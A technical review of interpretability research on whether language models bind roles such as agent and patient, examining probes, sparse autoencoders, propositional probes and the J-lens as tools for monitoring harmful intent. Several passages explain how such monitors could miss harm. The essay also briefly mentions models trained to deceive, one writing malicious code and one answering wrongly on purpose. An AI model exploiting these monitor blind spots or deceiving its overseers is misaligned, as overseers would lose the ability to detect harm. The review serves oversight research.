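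The researchers ran this test on the three embedding models but not on the language models. They also ran it on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists of six numbers, where a role is a place in the list. They withheld pairs such as "2 in first place", then replaced the network's activation with the encoder's prediction. The networks still produced the correct output 94% of the time on average (range 82% to 100%).

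It is less clear what kind of role the encoders found. Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand, and every sentence they fitted has the same template. The subject is always both the agent and the first person mentioned, so an encoder with the roles "first person" and "second person" would fit exactly as well. Passive sentences could distinguish these possibilities. If the role is "agent", an encoder fitted to active sentences should predict the activation for "the actor will be seen by the chef" when researchers assign the chef the agent role. The similarity results of Denning and colleagues suggest that it might do badly, although the added words "was" and "by" may account for some of the distance between an active sentence and its passive.

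*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examined models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters by disabling the neurons associated with each semantic role. Disabling the agent neurons hurt performance in the smaller models but improved it in the larger ones, where neurons for different roles interfered with one another. If this continues in models a thousand times larger, it will be difficult to control the agent role without affecting others, even where the role is easy to read.

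### Variables that don't depend on the word

Stronger evidence for reuse comes from tasks in which a word's usual meaning is no help. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B patterns made of random words, such as these:

- lamp river lamp
- cloud spoon cloud
- brick tiger …

The first two lines follow the pattern ABA, so the missing word is "brick". If they had followed ABB, it would be "tiger". The model was right 95% of the time. Three groups of attention heads perform most of the computation.

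1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within a line. At the second "lamp", attention goes to the first "lamp", but what it copies is mainly that word's place in the line. The result stands for "A" more than for "lamp".
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* look at the last word of each earlier line and predict that an A comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that is A in the current line, which is "brick".

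To separate the variable from the word, the researchers used pairs such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is variable A in the first and B in the second. When they copied the early heads' output from one kind of prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted towards the one that fits the source prompt's pattern. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had that effect only when hardly any heads were left.

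The variables are not perfectly abstract. In the first two groups, the heads' outputs were most alike when the variable was the same, but sharing a word also made them somewhat more alike. Yang and colleagues think this might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The variables A and B are also much simpler than a role like "agent", because they only represent which words match.

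In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch so they could control which fillers it saw. They trained it on short programs with lines such as "a = 1" and "b = a", and a last line that names the letter whose value the model must find. Finding that value takes up to four steps, and some of the other lines are irrelevant. In one version, they left out a tenth of all letter-number combinations, and the model did about as well as one trained on all of them. It could therefore bind a letter to a number that the letter had never stood for in training. The model could also follow chains of up to 13 steps when the answer wasn't near the top of the program.

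Early in training, the model learned only that the answer was a number, and it was right 12% of the time. Then it learned a shortcut, giving the number in the first or second line, which raised accuracy to 56%. It later learned to follow the chain, which raised accuracy above 99.9%.

The model kept part of the shortcut, though, and still took the number from the first line when the answer was there. Its accuracy on such programs fell sharply if they were much longer or shorter than those in training. So a network can have a general mechanism and still handle the most common cases with a shortcut, and ordinary tests won't show which one it is using.

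Linear probes would have given a misleading picture of this model. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the values of all the letters from the activation at the end of each line. At the best layer, the probes gave the correct value for 31% of the letters that had one, and the complete set of values 9% of the time. Yet swapping a small group of directions that encode numbers changed the model's answer as intended in 92% of cases. The model used the bindings, but they were spread over the lines of the program, so no single activation contained them all.

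### Roles come from varied training

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, looked for the conditions under which networks learn variables of this kind. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns with one example each, then measured whether the role was separate from the word.

They averaged the activations at the third word of ABA examples and of ABB examples and took the difference, as Feng and Steinhardt did with tags. They then used this difference to swap the third word's role in new prompts without changing any words. If the network represents roles separately from the words that fill them, it should now give the answer that the other pattern calls for.

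In the most important experiment, some words had a fixed role during training, appearing only as A or only as B. The test prompts reversed these roles. Swapping the role vector flipped 98% of the answers when no words had fixed roles, but almost none when every word did.

Both kinds of network got nearly all the answers right on prompts that resembled their training data. With fixed roles, a network can do this without comparing any words. The answer is always the first word of the incomplete line if the third word is from the A list, and the second word if it is from the B list.

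Other kinds of variety had similar effects.

| What varied | Little variety: answers flipped | More variety: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Words with a fixed role | all: almost 0% | none: 98% |
| Different training prompts | 200: almost 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 words: 5% | 500 or more: nearly 100% |
| Patterns to learn, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

In networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, the share of flipped answers rose sharply if training continued long after the network had solved the task. Larger networks seem more prone to this delay. With 50 words, the share was 0% for a 12-layer network when it first solved the task and 96% for a 2-layer network, which took longer to solve it. Li and Webb think the small network lacks the capacity for the shortcut.

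The effect of fixed roles also depends on vocabulary size. Networks trained only on words with fixed roles failed when the test reversed those roles if the vocabulary had 100 words, but answered correctly if it was much larger. A likely reason is that memorising which list each of 10,000 words belongs to is harder than checking whether two words match.

Attention was unnecessary. Li and Webb trained multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, and swapping the role vector flipped 100% of the networks' answers in all five runs with a large vocabulary. Fixed roles reduced that figure in the same way as in transformers. The main difference was that the perceptrons needed about twice as many training steps.

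They found a weaker version of the effect in a task like those with boxes and fruit. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". Swapping tags worked 100% of the time when any word could be either an entity or an attribute, but 44% of the time when each word could be only one of them. In ordinary text, most words are restricted in this way.

These networks are all small and learned a single artificial task. Of the three groups of heads found in Llama 3 70B, they developed only the symbol abstraction heads, so they are at best a partial model of how large language models learn roles.

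### When the assistant is nearly always the helper

The text used to train a language model as an assistant probably has fixed roles too, since in nearly all the example conversations the assistant helps and the human receives help. None of these experiments measured how this affects a model's representation of roles, so the following is inference from much smaller networks.

The agent role itself is probably general. Before a model learns to be an assistant, it is trained on text in which nurses, dogs, companies and storms do things and have things done to them. This text uses tens of thousands of words in a great variety of sentences. In Li and Webb's experiments, variety of this kind produced roles that worked even for words that had appeared only in the opposite role. The training text will also include many machines that harm people, because novels and news reports describe them, but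 a model could probably assign the roles correctly in "the assistant harmed the user" even without those examples.

It is less certain that the model would connect this role to itself. "Me" is a single filler, and one association is easy to memorise even when the vocabulary is large. A model could have a general agent role for everyone else and also learn, from thousands of conversations, that whatever the assistant does is help. Wu and colleagues found that their small transformer kept a shortcut alongside a general mechanism in this way. Such a model might correctly analyse a story in which an assistant harms a user, and still represent its own harmful answer as help. Ordinary text uses "I" in many roles, but that might not prevent the error, because "I" there usually refers to somebody else.

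A monitor could learn the same shortcut. If researchers fit a readout for "the assistant is the agent" to ordinary conversations, it may detect only that an assistant is present, because the two nearly always go together. A readout fitted to examples about nurses and drivers avoids this problem but may not transfer to the assistant.

Li and Webb's method could be used to test whether a model uses the same roles for the assistant and the user as for third parties. Researchers could estimate a role vector from sentences about third parties, such as "the nurse harmed the driver" and its reversal, and use it to swap the roles in sentences about the assistant and the user. If the model has one agent role for everyone, the swap should change its answer to "who got hurt?" as often in these sentences as in those about the nurse and the driver. Running the test on the same model before and after assistant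 training would show whether that training makes the role depend on who fills it.

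## Do sparse autoencoders find relations or only their parts?

In the experiments on tags and roles, researchers decided beforehand what to look for, such as an order number or a grammatical subject, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require that. If a model has a direction for "a human whom I harmed", a large enough SAE dictionary might contain it. But its contents also depend on what SAE training rewards.

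### Why "red triangle" can beat "red" plus "triangle"

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero. Its decoder uses them to build a copy of the activation,

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where each d is the direction of a dictionary entry, with length one, and b is a constant vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the squared error of the copy. S measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the first term is directly tied to what the model does.

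Suppose a model stores "red" and "triangle" as directions at right angles, and both have strength 1 when it reads about a red triangle. Two entries can reproduce this activation exactly, but so can a single entry that points halfway between the two directions, with strength √2. If S counts active entries, the penalty is 2λ for the pair and λ for the single entry. If S adds up the strengths, the penalties are 2λ and about 1.41λ. The single entry has the lower penalty either way, so "red triangle" is likely to get its own entry if red triangles are common. Rare combinations are less likely to get one, because ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate entries but 100 combined ones.

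The same pressure could produce an entry for "I harm a human". Whether that entry would represent the relation depends on how the model combines concepts. If the model adds its directions for "me", "harm" and "human", the entry will respond just as strongly to "a human harms me". If it uses matrix binding, the entry would point along A·me + harm + B·human. With all these directions at right angles, it would respond a third as strongly to the reversed sentence, because the two sentences would share only the "harm" term. A label such as "AI harming people" is therefore weak evidence that an entry represents the relation until someone tests the entry on both sentences.

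The entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can in principle include roles. Zhang and McCoy, who derive SAEs mathematically from tensor products, got good entries for pairs such as "actor as subject" when they added labels for those pairs to the training. An SAE trained without labels may still learn such pairs, which would be the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predict.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionaries of dictionaries

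*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) summarises other side effects of the sparsity penalty. Researchers noticed *feature splitting* in 2023. A dictionary may have one entry for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation in general, and larger dictionaries split more. In *feature absorption*, described in 2024, the general entry exists but doesn't activate in some cases where it should. An entry for female names might be inactive for "Lily" because a separate "Lily" entry already covers what the name shares with other female names. An entry for "human" could likewise switch off whenever an entry for "child" is active, so a monitor that relies on the "human" entry would miss harm to children.

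*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained further autoencoders on dictionary entries and found that many were roughly sums of a few more basic entries. This method can split "red triangle" into "red" and "triangle", but splitting an entry for harm wouldn't show who did the harm unless the basic entries already included roles.

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in 2025, train nested dictionaries together and require the smaller ones to reconstruct activations without the larger ones. This encourages general entries and reduces all three problems, but doesn't eliminate them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) evaluates SAEs trained on images and finds that absorption still damages concept hierarchies. Absorption also has a softer form, in which the general entry weakens as the specific one strengthens.

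A harder problem for reuse is that SAEs can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations in which, for example, concept 1 occurred with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3. When they then tested the SAEs on concepts 1 and 3 together, the SAEs often failed to identify the active concepts. Replacing the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best strengths for each activation didn't solve the problem. The same search worked almost perfectly when the researchers gave it the true directions, so the main fault was in the directions the SAEs had learned. Harm by an AI system is rare in ordinary text, so it may be one of the combinations that an SAE gets wrong.

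### A yellow shovel is still a shovel

If entries represent the parts of what a text describes, then adding a part should add entries without changing the existing ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". It used 200 series of such sentences, with up to five adjectives each, and compared the entries active at the noun.

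Typically, 20% to 60% of the entries active for the plain noun switched off in the longer phrase. The share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network. The trends were similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs can do better, since sufficiently wide ones passed the same kind of test on artificial activations that were sums of known features.

Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations for the losses. Interference between overlapping directions seems too weak to cause such large ones. If absorption were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs should have behaved differently, but they showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost entries had been active earlier in the computation, so the model may already have used them.

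Some of the losses may also be harmless. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a", and an entry for words in that position should switch off when "yellow" comes between the two. Automatically generated labels fitted the lost entries slightly less well than the ones that stayed active, so it is hard to know how many of the lost entries were about shovels.

Even so, this is a problem for a monitor that triggers only when "me", "harm" and "human" are all active. If an extra adjective switched off each entry with 30% probability, independently of the others, all three would remain active only about a third of the time.

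Some of the changes follow a pattern. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for entries that respond in the same direction across several related changes to a prompt. In 27 SAEs for eight models, the entries it selected kept responding in the same direction on new prompt variants. Researchers could use the same approach to look for entries that change whenever two people swap roles. Adjectives can't provide this test, because a yellow shovel has no agent and patient to swap.

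Some entries may track connections without having a fixed meaning. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies entries that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, many of these come in pairs that point in opposite directions. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

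Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and had another language model judge which entry's examples the new text resembled. For the best pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. This would make sense if the entries pointed to whatever idea was current, although Sun and colleagues say it doesn't directly prove a binding mechanism. A monitor couldn't give such an entry a permanent label, for the same reason it couldn't give one to the tag "second entity".

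### Do the effects of entries add up?

The decoder adds entries together, but the layers that come afterwards may not treat them as separate. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far their effects on behaviour add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active entries at one token and removed hundreds of different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After each removal they recorded a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as how strongly it prefers the right answer to a wrong one. They then fitted the best rule that gives each entry a fixed effect and adds up the effects. Their score is

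variation that this rule leaves unexplained ÷ total variation across the subsets

For example, suppose there are only two entries. The behaviour measures 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both. The best additive rule predicts −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 for these cases. It leaves 11% of the variation unexplained because the effect of both entries together is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

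Ma and colleagues tested three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. The typical unexplained share was small, from 1.5% to 8.2%. In all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, it was lower than when the researchers divided the same part of the activation along random directions, so the SAE's entries are better units than arbitrary directions. For verb agreement in Mistral, the share was about 2% with the SAE's entries and 12% with random directions.

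Adding a term for each pair of entries improved the predictions in every setting. On average, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of new subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The gain was much larger in an experiment that combined 16 published steering directions in Llama and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. There the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779, and the unexplained share fell from 64% to 39%. The separate effects of several features may therefore not add up when a model is steered with all of them at once.

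A pair term has no order, so an interaction between "human" and "harm" doesn't show whether the human causes the harm or suffers it. A small unexplained share doesn't mean that roles are missing either, because the dictionary could have entries for "me as agent" and "human as patient" whose effects add up. A more informative test would compare the interaction between the same two entries in "I harm a human" and "a human harms me". If it differed, later layers would have to be using information about roles from elsewhere in the activation.

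The behaviour in the study closest to this is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, who receives the drink. But a model can get it right by choosing the name that has occurred only once, without representing giver and recipient.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small's activations at the last token of such prompts. Several entries were specific to one name and were far more active when that name was the recipient than when it was the giver. This looks like a filler bound to a role. But at the last token, the recipient's name is also the correct next word, so these entries could represent either "Mary is the recipient" or "the next word is Mary".

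These entries also gave little control over the model's answers. After Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still got 98% of the prompts right. Together they accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. When the prompts were reworded, the entries were still mostly active in the right cases, but removing them had much less effect. A monitor based on them could therefore do well in tests but still be a poor guide to what drives the answer.

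### Multiplying features

Since pairs of entries interact, an obvious repair is to put interactions into the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the ordinary encoder but changed the decoder to

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖcᵢⱼₖ

Each pair of entries active together adds its own direction bᵢⱼ, and each triple adds a direction cᵢⱼₖ. To avoid storing billions of directions, the method builds them all from a small shared set. In one example, the entries for "star" and "coffee" combine to give Starbucks, a meaning that is not just the sum of the two.

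In GPT-2 small, about 292,000 pairs among the 10,000 most used entries had a non-negligible interaction. Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 pairs on how well the interaction matched the concept expected from its two parts, and 8,550 of them (12%) scored above 0.9. The interactions reflect more than how often entries occur together, since their strength had almost no correlation with co-occurrence (0.06, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary SAE).

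The products still don't represent who does what. The method multiplies the two entries' vectors element by element, so "human" and "harm" give the same direction in either order. The table shows which products are active for the contrast set, assuming the dictionary has plain entries for "me", "harm" and "human" and each entry has strength 1 whenever the sentence mentions its concept.

| Sentence | me × harm | human × harm | me × human |
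|---|---|---|---|
| I harm a human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A human harms me | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone else harms a human | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I harm an animal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I prevent harm to a human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A human is harmed while I am uninvolved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm is only discussed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the seven sentences have identical rows, and the triple product is 1 for exactly those four. Other entries, such as one for "prevent", might separate some of them, but an ordinary SAE could use those too. If the encoder gives two activations the same strengths, no product of those strengths can distinguish them.

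Adding entries for "agent" and "patient" wouldn't solve this. Smolensky's scheme multiplies only "me" by "agent" and "human" by "patient". PolySAE multiplies every active entry by every other, so it would also include "me" times "patient" and "human" times "agent", and both sentences would again give the same result. To represent roles, the encoder would have to output two strengths for each concept, one as agent and one as patient.

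Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE made it name a different pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the researchers added only the sum aᵢ + aⱼ, without the interaction direction bᵢⱼ. The result suggests that training with interactions improves the individual entries, but it doesn't show whether the interactions themselves can be used for steering.

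### Trees and labelled slots

In Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE, most entries have a parent and can be active only if that parent is. Training also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones, which pushes parents towards the general concept that their children refine. From time to time, the method moves unused children to parents that need more of them.

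The second requirement matters because being active together is weak evidence that two entries are related. In one of the dictionaries, an entry for words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever an entry for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the usual test would wrongly classify party politics as a subcategory of time. In GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs produced substantially more genuine parent–child pairs than other designs, but they also had many entries that were never active.

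If training placed "child" below "human", a tree of this kind could keep "human" active whenever "child" is active. It helps much less with roles, because the branches lead from the general to the specific, and an agent is not a specific kind of harm. "Harm done by me" could appear below "harm", but training doesn't favour it over "harm done with a knife". Each entry also has only one parent, so "human as patient" could be grouped with other entries about humans or with other patients, but not both. Cao and colleagues didn't test sentences with reversed roles.

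Researchers can reserve SAE entries for chosen relations instead of hoping that training produces them. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave an SAE a labelled slot for each of six relations, such as birth city and university, alongside 10,000 ordinary entries. They first trained it in the usual way, on a GPT-2 model that had learned facts about 1,000 invented people, and then added three terms to the loss. The first trains the slot for the relation in the question to be the most active, the second penalises correlations between the slots and the ordinary entries, and the third trains the slots to help predict the answer.

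In layer 6, the right slot was the most active for all the test questions and for 91% of questions with new wording. When the model was about to answer a question about someone's birth date, adding the direction for "university" made it name that person's university instead. Such swaps worked 85% of the time according to the paper's results section, and 94.8% according to its abstract. When the direction was added at five times the best strength, the success rate fell to 23%.

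Another experiment used 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. The "mentor" slot was always the most active at the mentor's name, and the "classmate" slot at the classmate's. The tokens at which the slots are active therefore distinguish this question from one about the mentor of Barbara's classmate, which contains the same relations in the opposite order. A slot by itself identifies a relation but not its participants, so a "harm" slot would respond to "I harm a human", "a human harms me", "someone else harms a human" and "I harm an animal" alike.

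Researchers could define a slot more narrowly, as "harm to a human caused by me", and train it on the whole contrast set. If the activations contain the relation, such a slot might well pass the readability test. But it would be a classifier that researchers had built, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the neat match between slots and relations comes from their training objective and may not reflect how the model organises the information. Reuse would need a separate test with new agents and victims. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) reports that a supervised dictionary can handle new combinations of concepts in prompts for an image generator. But AlignSAE's test with new wording used questions about the same 1,000 people, so it doesn't show whether a slot for harm would work for a victim who never appeared in its training.

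## Can tools that read a model's concepts tell who does what to whom?

An SAE slot for harm can identify the relation without identifying the people in it. *Propositional probes* are designed to identify both by turning activations into complete statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built them for Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer assistant model, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024).

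### Joining words into statements

Feng and colleagues used texts that describe two people and give each a home country, a favourite food and a job. The 60 names and 71 attributes allow 4,260 possible statements. They found a direction for each of the 131 names and attributes and then joined the ones they detected, rather than training a probe for each statement.

1. At each token, take the inner product of the activation with every name's direction, and likewise for countries, foods and jobs. If the highest score in a group passes a threshold, that item is present.
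2. Compare each attribute's binding tag with the tags of all the names.
3. Join the attribute to the name with the most similar tag.

The second step requires knowing which part of an activation contains the tag. To find out, the researchers took texts about two people and moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered adding a small vector x to the first name and y to the first country, and subtracting the same vectors from the second pair. If F(x, y) is the average probability that the model gives to the right country, then F(0, 0) = 0.5, and F rises when x and y work as matching tags. Roughly,

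F(x, y) ≈ 0.5 + xᵀHy

where the matrix H consists of second derivatives of F. The 50 strongest directions in H, out of 5,120 dimensions, form the *binding subspace*. Swapping only this part of two names' activations made the model swap their countries, even in texts about three people.

Feng and colleagues fitted the probes to sentences made from a template, then tested the probes on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. "Overlap" is the number of statements that are both reported and true, divided by the number that are reported, true, or both. For example, if six statements are reported, six are true, and five are both, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

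| Text | Asking: all six right | Probes: all six right | Asking: overlap | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| English story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| English story, after the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

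In the last three rows, the statements stay mostly correct when the model's answers don't, which is the reason to want such probes. The instruction to answer the opposite is a mild test, since a model has to compute the right answer to avoid it. The last row is stronger evidence. The joining step also matters a great deal, since replacing the binding subspace with a random one reduced the overlap on template sentences from 0.99 to 0.33.

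In another test, the texts stated the genders of two people in gender-stereotyped jobs. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased. Dai and colleagues later repeated this comparison and also found that the probes stayed more accurate than the model's answers when the facts went against the stereotype.

Word order can cause the probes to make errors. When a text introduced two friends and then gave the home country of "the latter" before that of "the former", the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Matching countries to people at random would give 25%, and matching them by order of mention would give 0%, so the subspace seems to contain a mixture of order and actual binding. In most of the errors, both countries were assigned to the same person. Allowing only one country per person raised the score to 76%, but a similar rule wouldn't work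 for harm, because one agent can harm several people.

A bigger obstacle is that these probes never need to identify roles. They infer the relation from the type of attribute, so a country always means LivesIn. In "the nurse harmed the driver", both participants are people, so their type doesn't show who was harmed. Comparing tags doesn't either, because the comparison is symmetric. Feng and colleagues leave role binding to future work, along with facts that change over time. Changing facts may also be difficult to read. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), probes at the last token of Llama 3.1 70B could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes after a series of changes.

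### Why concepts are not enough

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues generally for reading propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A tool would also need to identify the model's attitude to the proposition, because the model may believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers uses "belief" and "desire" loosely, so that even a thermostat can have a goal, and his argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have minds.

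He proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, an 80% credence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. For an assistant, "I harm a human" could appear as a goal, as a judgement about a past mistake, or as a supposition while the model checks whether a plan is safe. The roles are the same in all three entries, but only the first is a plan to do harm, so a monitor needs to know the attitude as well as the roles.

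Chalmers finds propositional probes promising because they exploit the way statements are built from parts. But someone has to list the possible parts beforehand, and training requires texts for which the facts are known. It is unclear how to extend the probes to goals, since researchers would first need an independent way to know a model's goals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a list, but they mostly yield concepts, and no dictionary could have an entry for every proposition. Chalmers suggests using an SAE to find the concepts and a binding probe to join them. If the probe used the symmetric comparison described above, it would join "me", "harm" and "human" in the same way regardless of who did the harm.

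### Words a model is disposed to say

A newer tool produces something close to a log of concepts without a trained dictionary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the words that an activation makes a model likely to say, immediately or later in the text. They mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

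The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, takes the last layer's rule for scoring a next word w (an inner product with a fixed vector u) and extends it to earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ changes the final activations at the same token and all later ones. They averaged the resulting matrices over many tokens in a thousand texts, which gives one matrix J for the layer. Leaving out a normalisation step,

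score of w = u · (Jh) = v · h, with v = Jᵀu

so every word has its own direction v at each layer. The method resembles the linear maps for relations such as "plays the instrument", but it covers the model's whole vocabulary. Averaging is important because it removes whatever the activation happens to do in one particular text.

Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a typical token. An activation's *J-space* component is the part that a positively weighted sum of so few directions can reproduce. This component accounts for at most a tenth of the variance.

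To test whether the model reasons with this component, the researchers used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When they replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, and that the swaps didn't work just because the spider direction contains some of the direction for "8".

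The rest of the activation also contains information about spiders, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the two parts. They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, although that component made up 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as intended in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values.

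Other tasks hardly use the J-space. When a passage was in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer about which language it was, and made it name Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions across many layers destroyed multi-step reasoning but had almost no effect on tasks such as finding an answer in a passage.

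Gurnee and colleagues call these representations a *workspace*, after a theory in which a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. Others have repeated the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, according to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the lens did worse than a simpler method on both versions of GPT-2 tested, so it may need a larger or newer model to work well.

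The J-lens is appealing for monitoring because it takes little compute and its output is readable. In a model trained to write malicious code, for example, it showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". But a list of words doesn't show who is tricking whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without any indication of how they fit together. They think it plausible that the model assigns roles to the concepts in its workspace in a way their lens can't detect.

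The J-space component is a weighted sum of word directions, like me + harm + human. It could differ between "I harm a human" and "a human harms me" only if the weights changed or different words, such as "victim", became active.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space contains roles. They used two base models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-12B, and one model trained to follow instructions, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Their sentences come in groups of four, covering every combination of a target person's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second). After each sentence, the model completed an answer to a question such as "Who treated someone?" The table gives log [P(doctor) / P(lawyer)] for one group.

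| Sentence | Doctor's role | Preference for "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The sign is correct in every row, so the model represents who did the treating regardless of word order. There were 600 such groups, using three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) in four kinds of construction. These included active and passive sentences, relative clauses, sentences about giving, and clefts such as "It was the doctor who treated the nurse".

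Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the target's role from the whole activation, from its J-space component, and from the remainder. Since the J-space component is a sum of at most 16 word directions, they also tried a random 16-dimensional subspace. The table shows the range of accuracy across the three models, where 0.50 is chance.

| Source | Known pairs, end of sentence | New pairs, target's token |
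|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.98–0.99 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Activation without J-space component | 0.95–0.98 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Random subspace | 0.59–0.64 | 0.58–0.71 |
| J-space component | 0.57–0.59 | 0.51–0.52 |

In the first column, the J-space scored slightly lower than the random subspace in every model. So roles are easy to read from the residual stream, but they can barely be read from the part that the J-lens shows.

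More flexible probes and different settings didn't change the order, but some of these checks provide less support than they seem to. When the researchers varied the layer or drew new random subspaces, some of the reported scores were around 0.32. This is close to the results for new pairs at the end of the sentence, so these checks probably used a test on which even the whole activation scores poorly.

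The result is also limited because the model read each sentence before the question about it, when the task didn't yet require it to identify roles. Gurnee and colleagues found that the length of a line of text appeared in the J-space only when the model had to report or reason about it. The same might be true of roles. A stronger test would put the question first, or read the J-space just before the answer. The experiment shows that the J-space doesn't routinely contain the roles in a sentence the model has just read, but it doesn't test whether the J-space contains the roles in a plan the model is working on.

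### Does the role carry over to new people?

A probe could reach the score of 0.98–0.99 with unrelated features for "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent", so the score does not show that the models have a general agent role. Training on two pairs and testing on the third checks whether the features are reused across pairs. In that test, the accuracy for whole activations at the target's own token was only 0.59–0.64.

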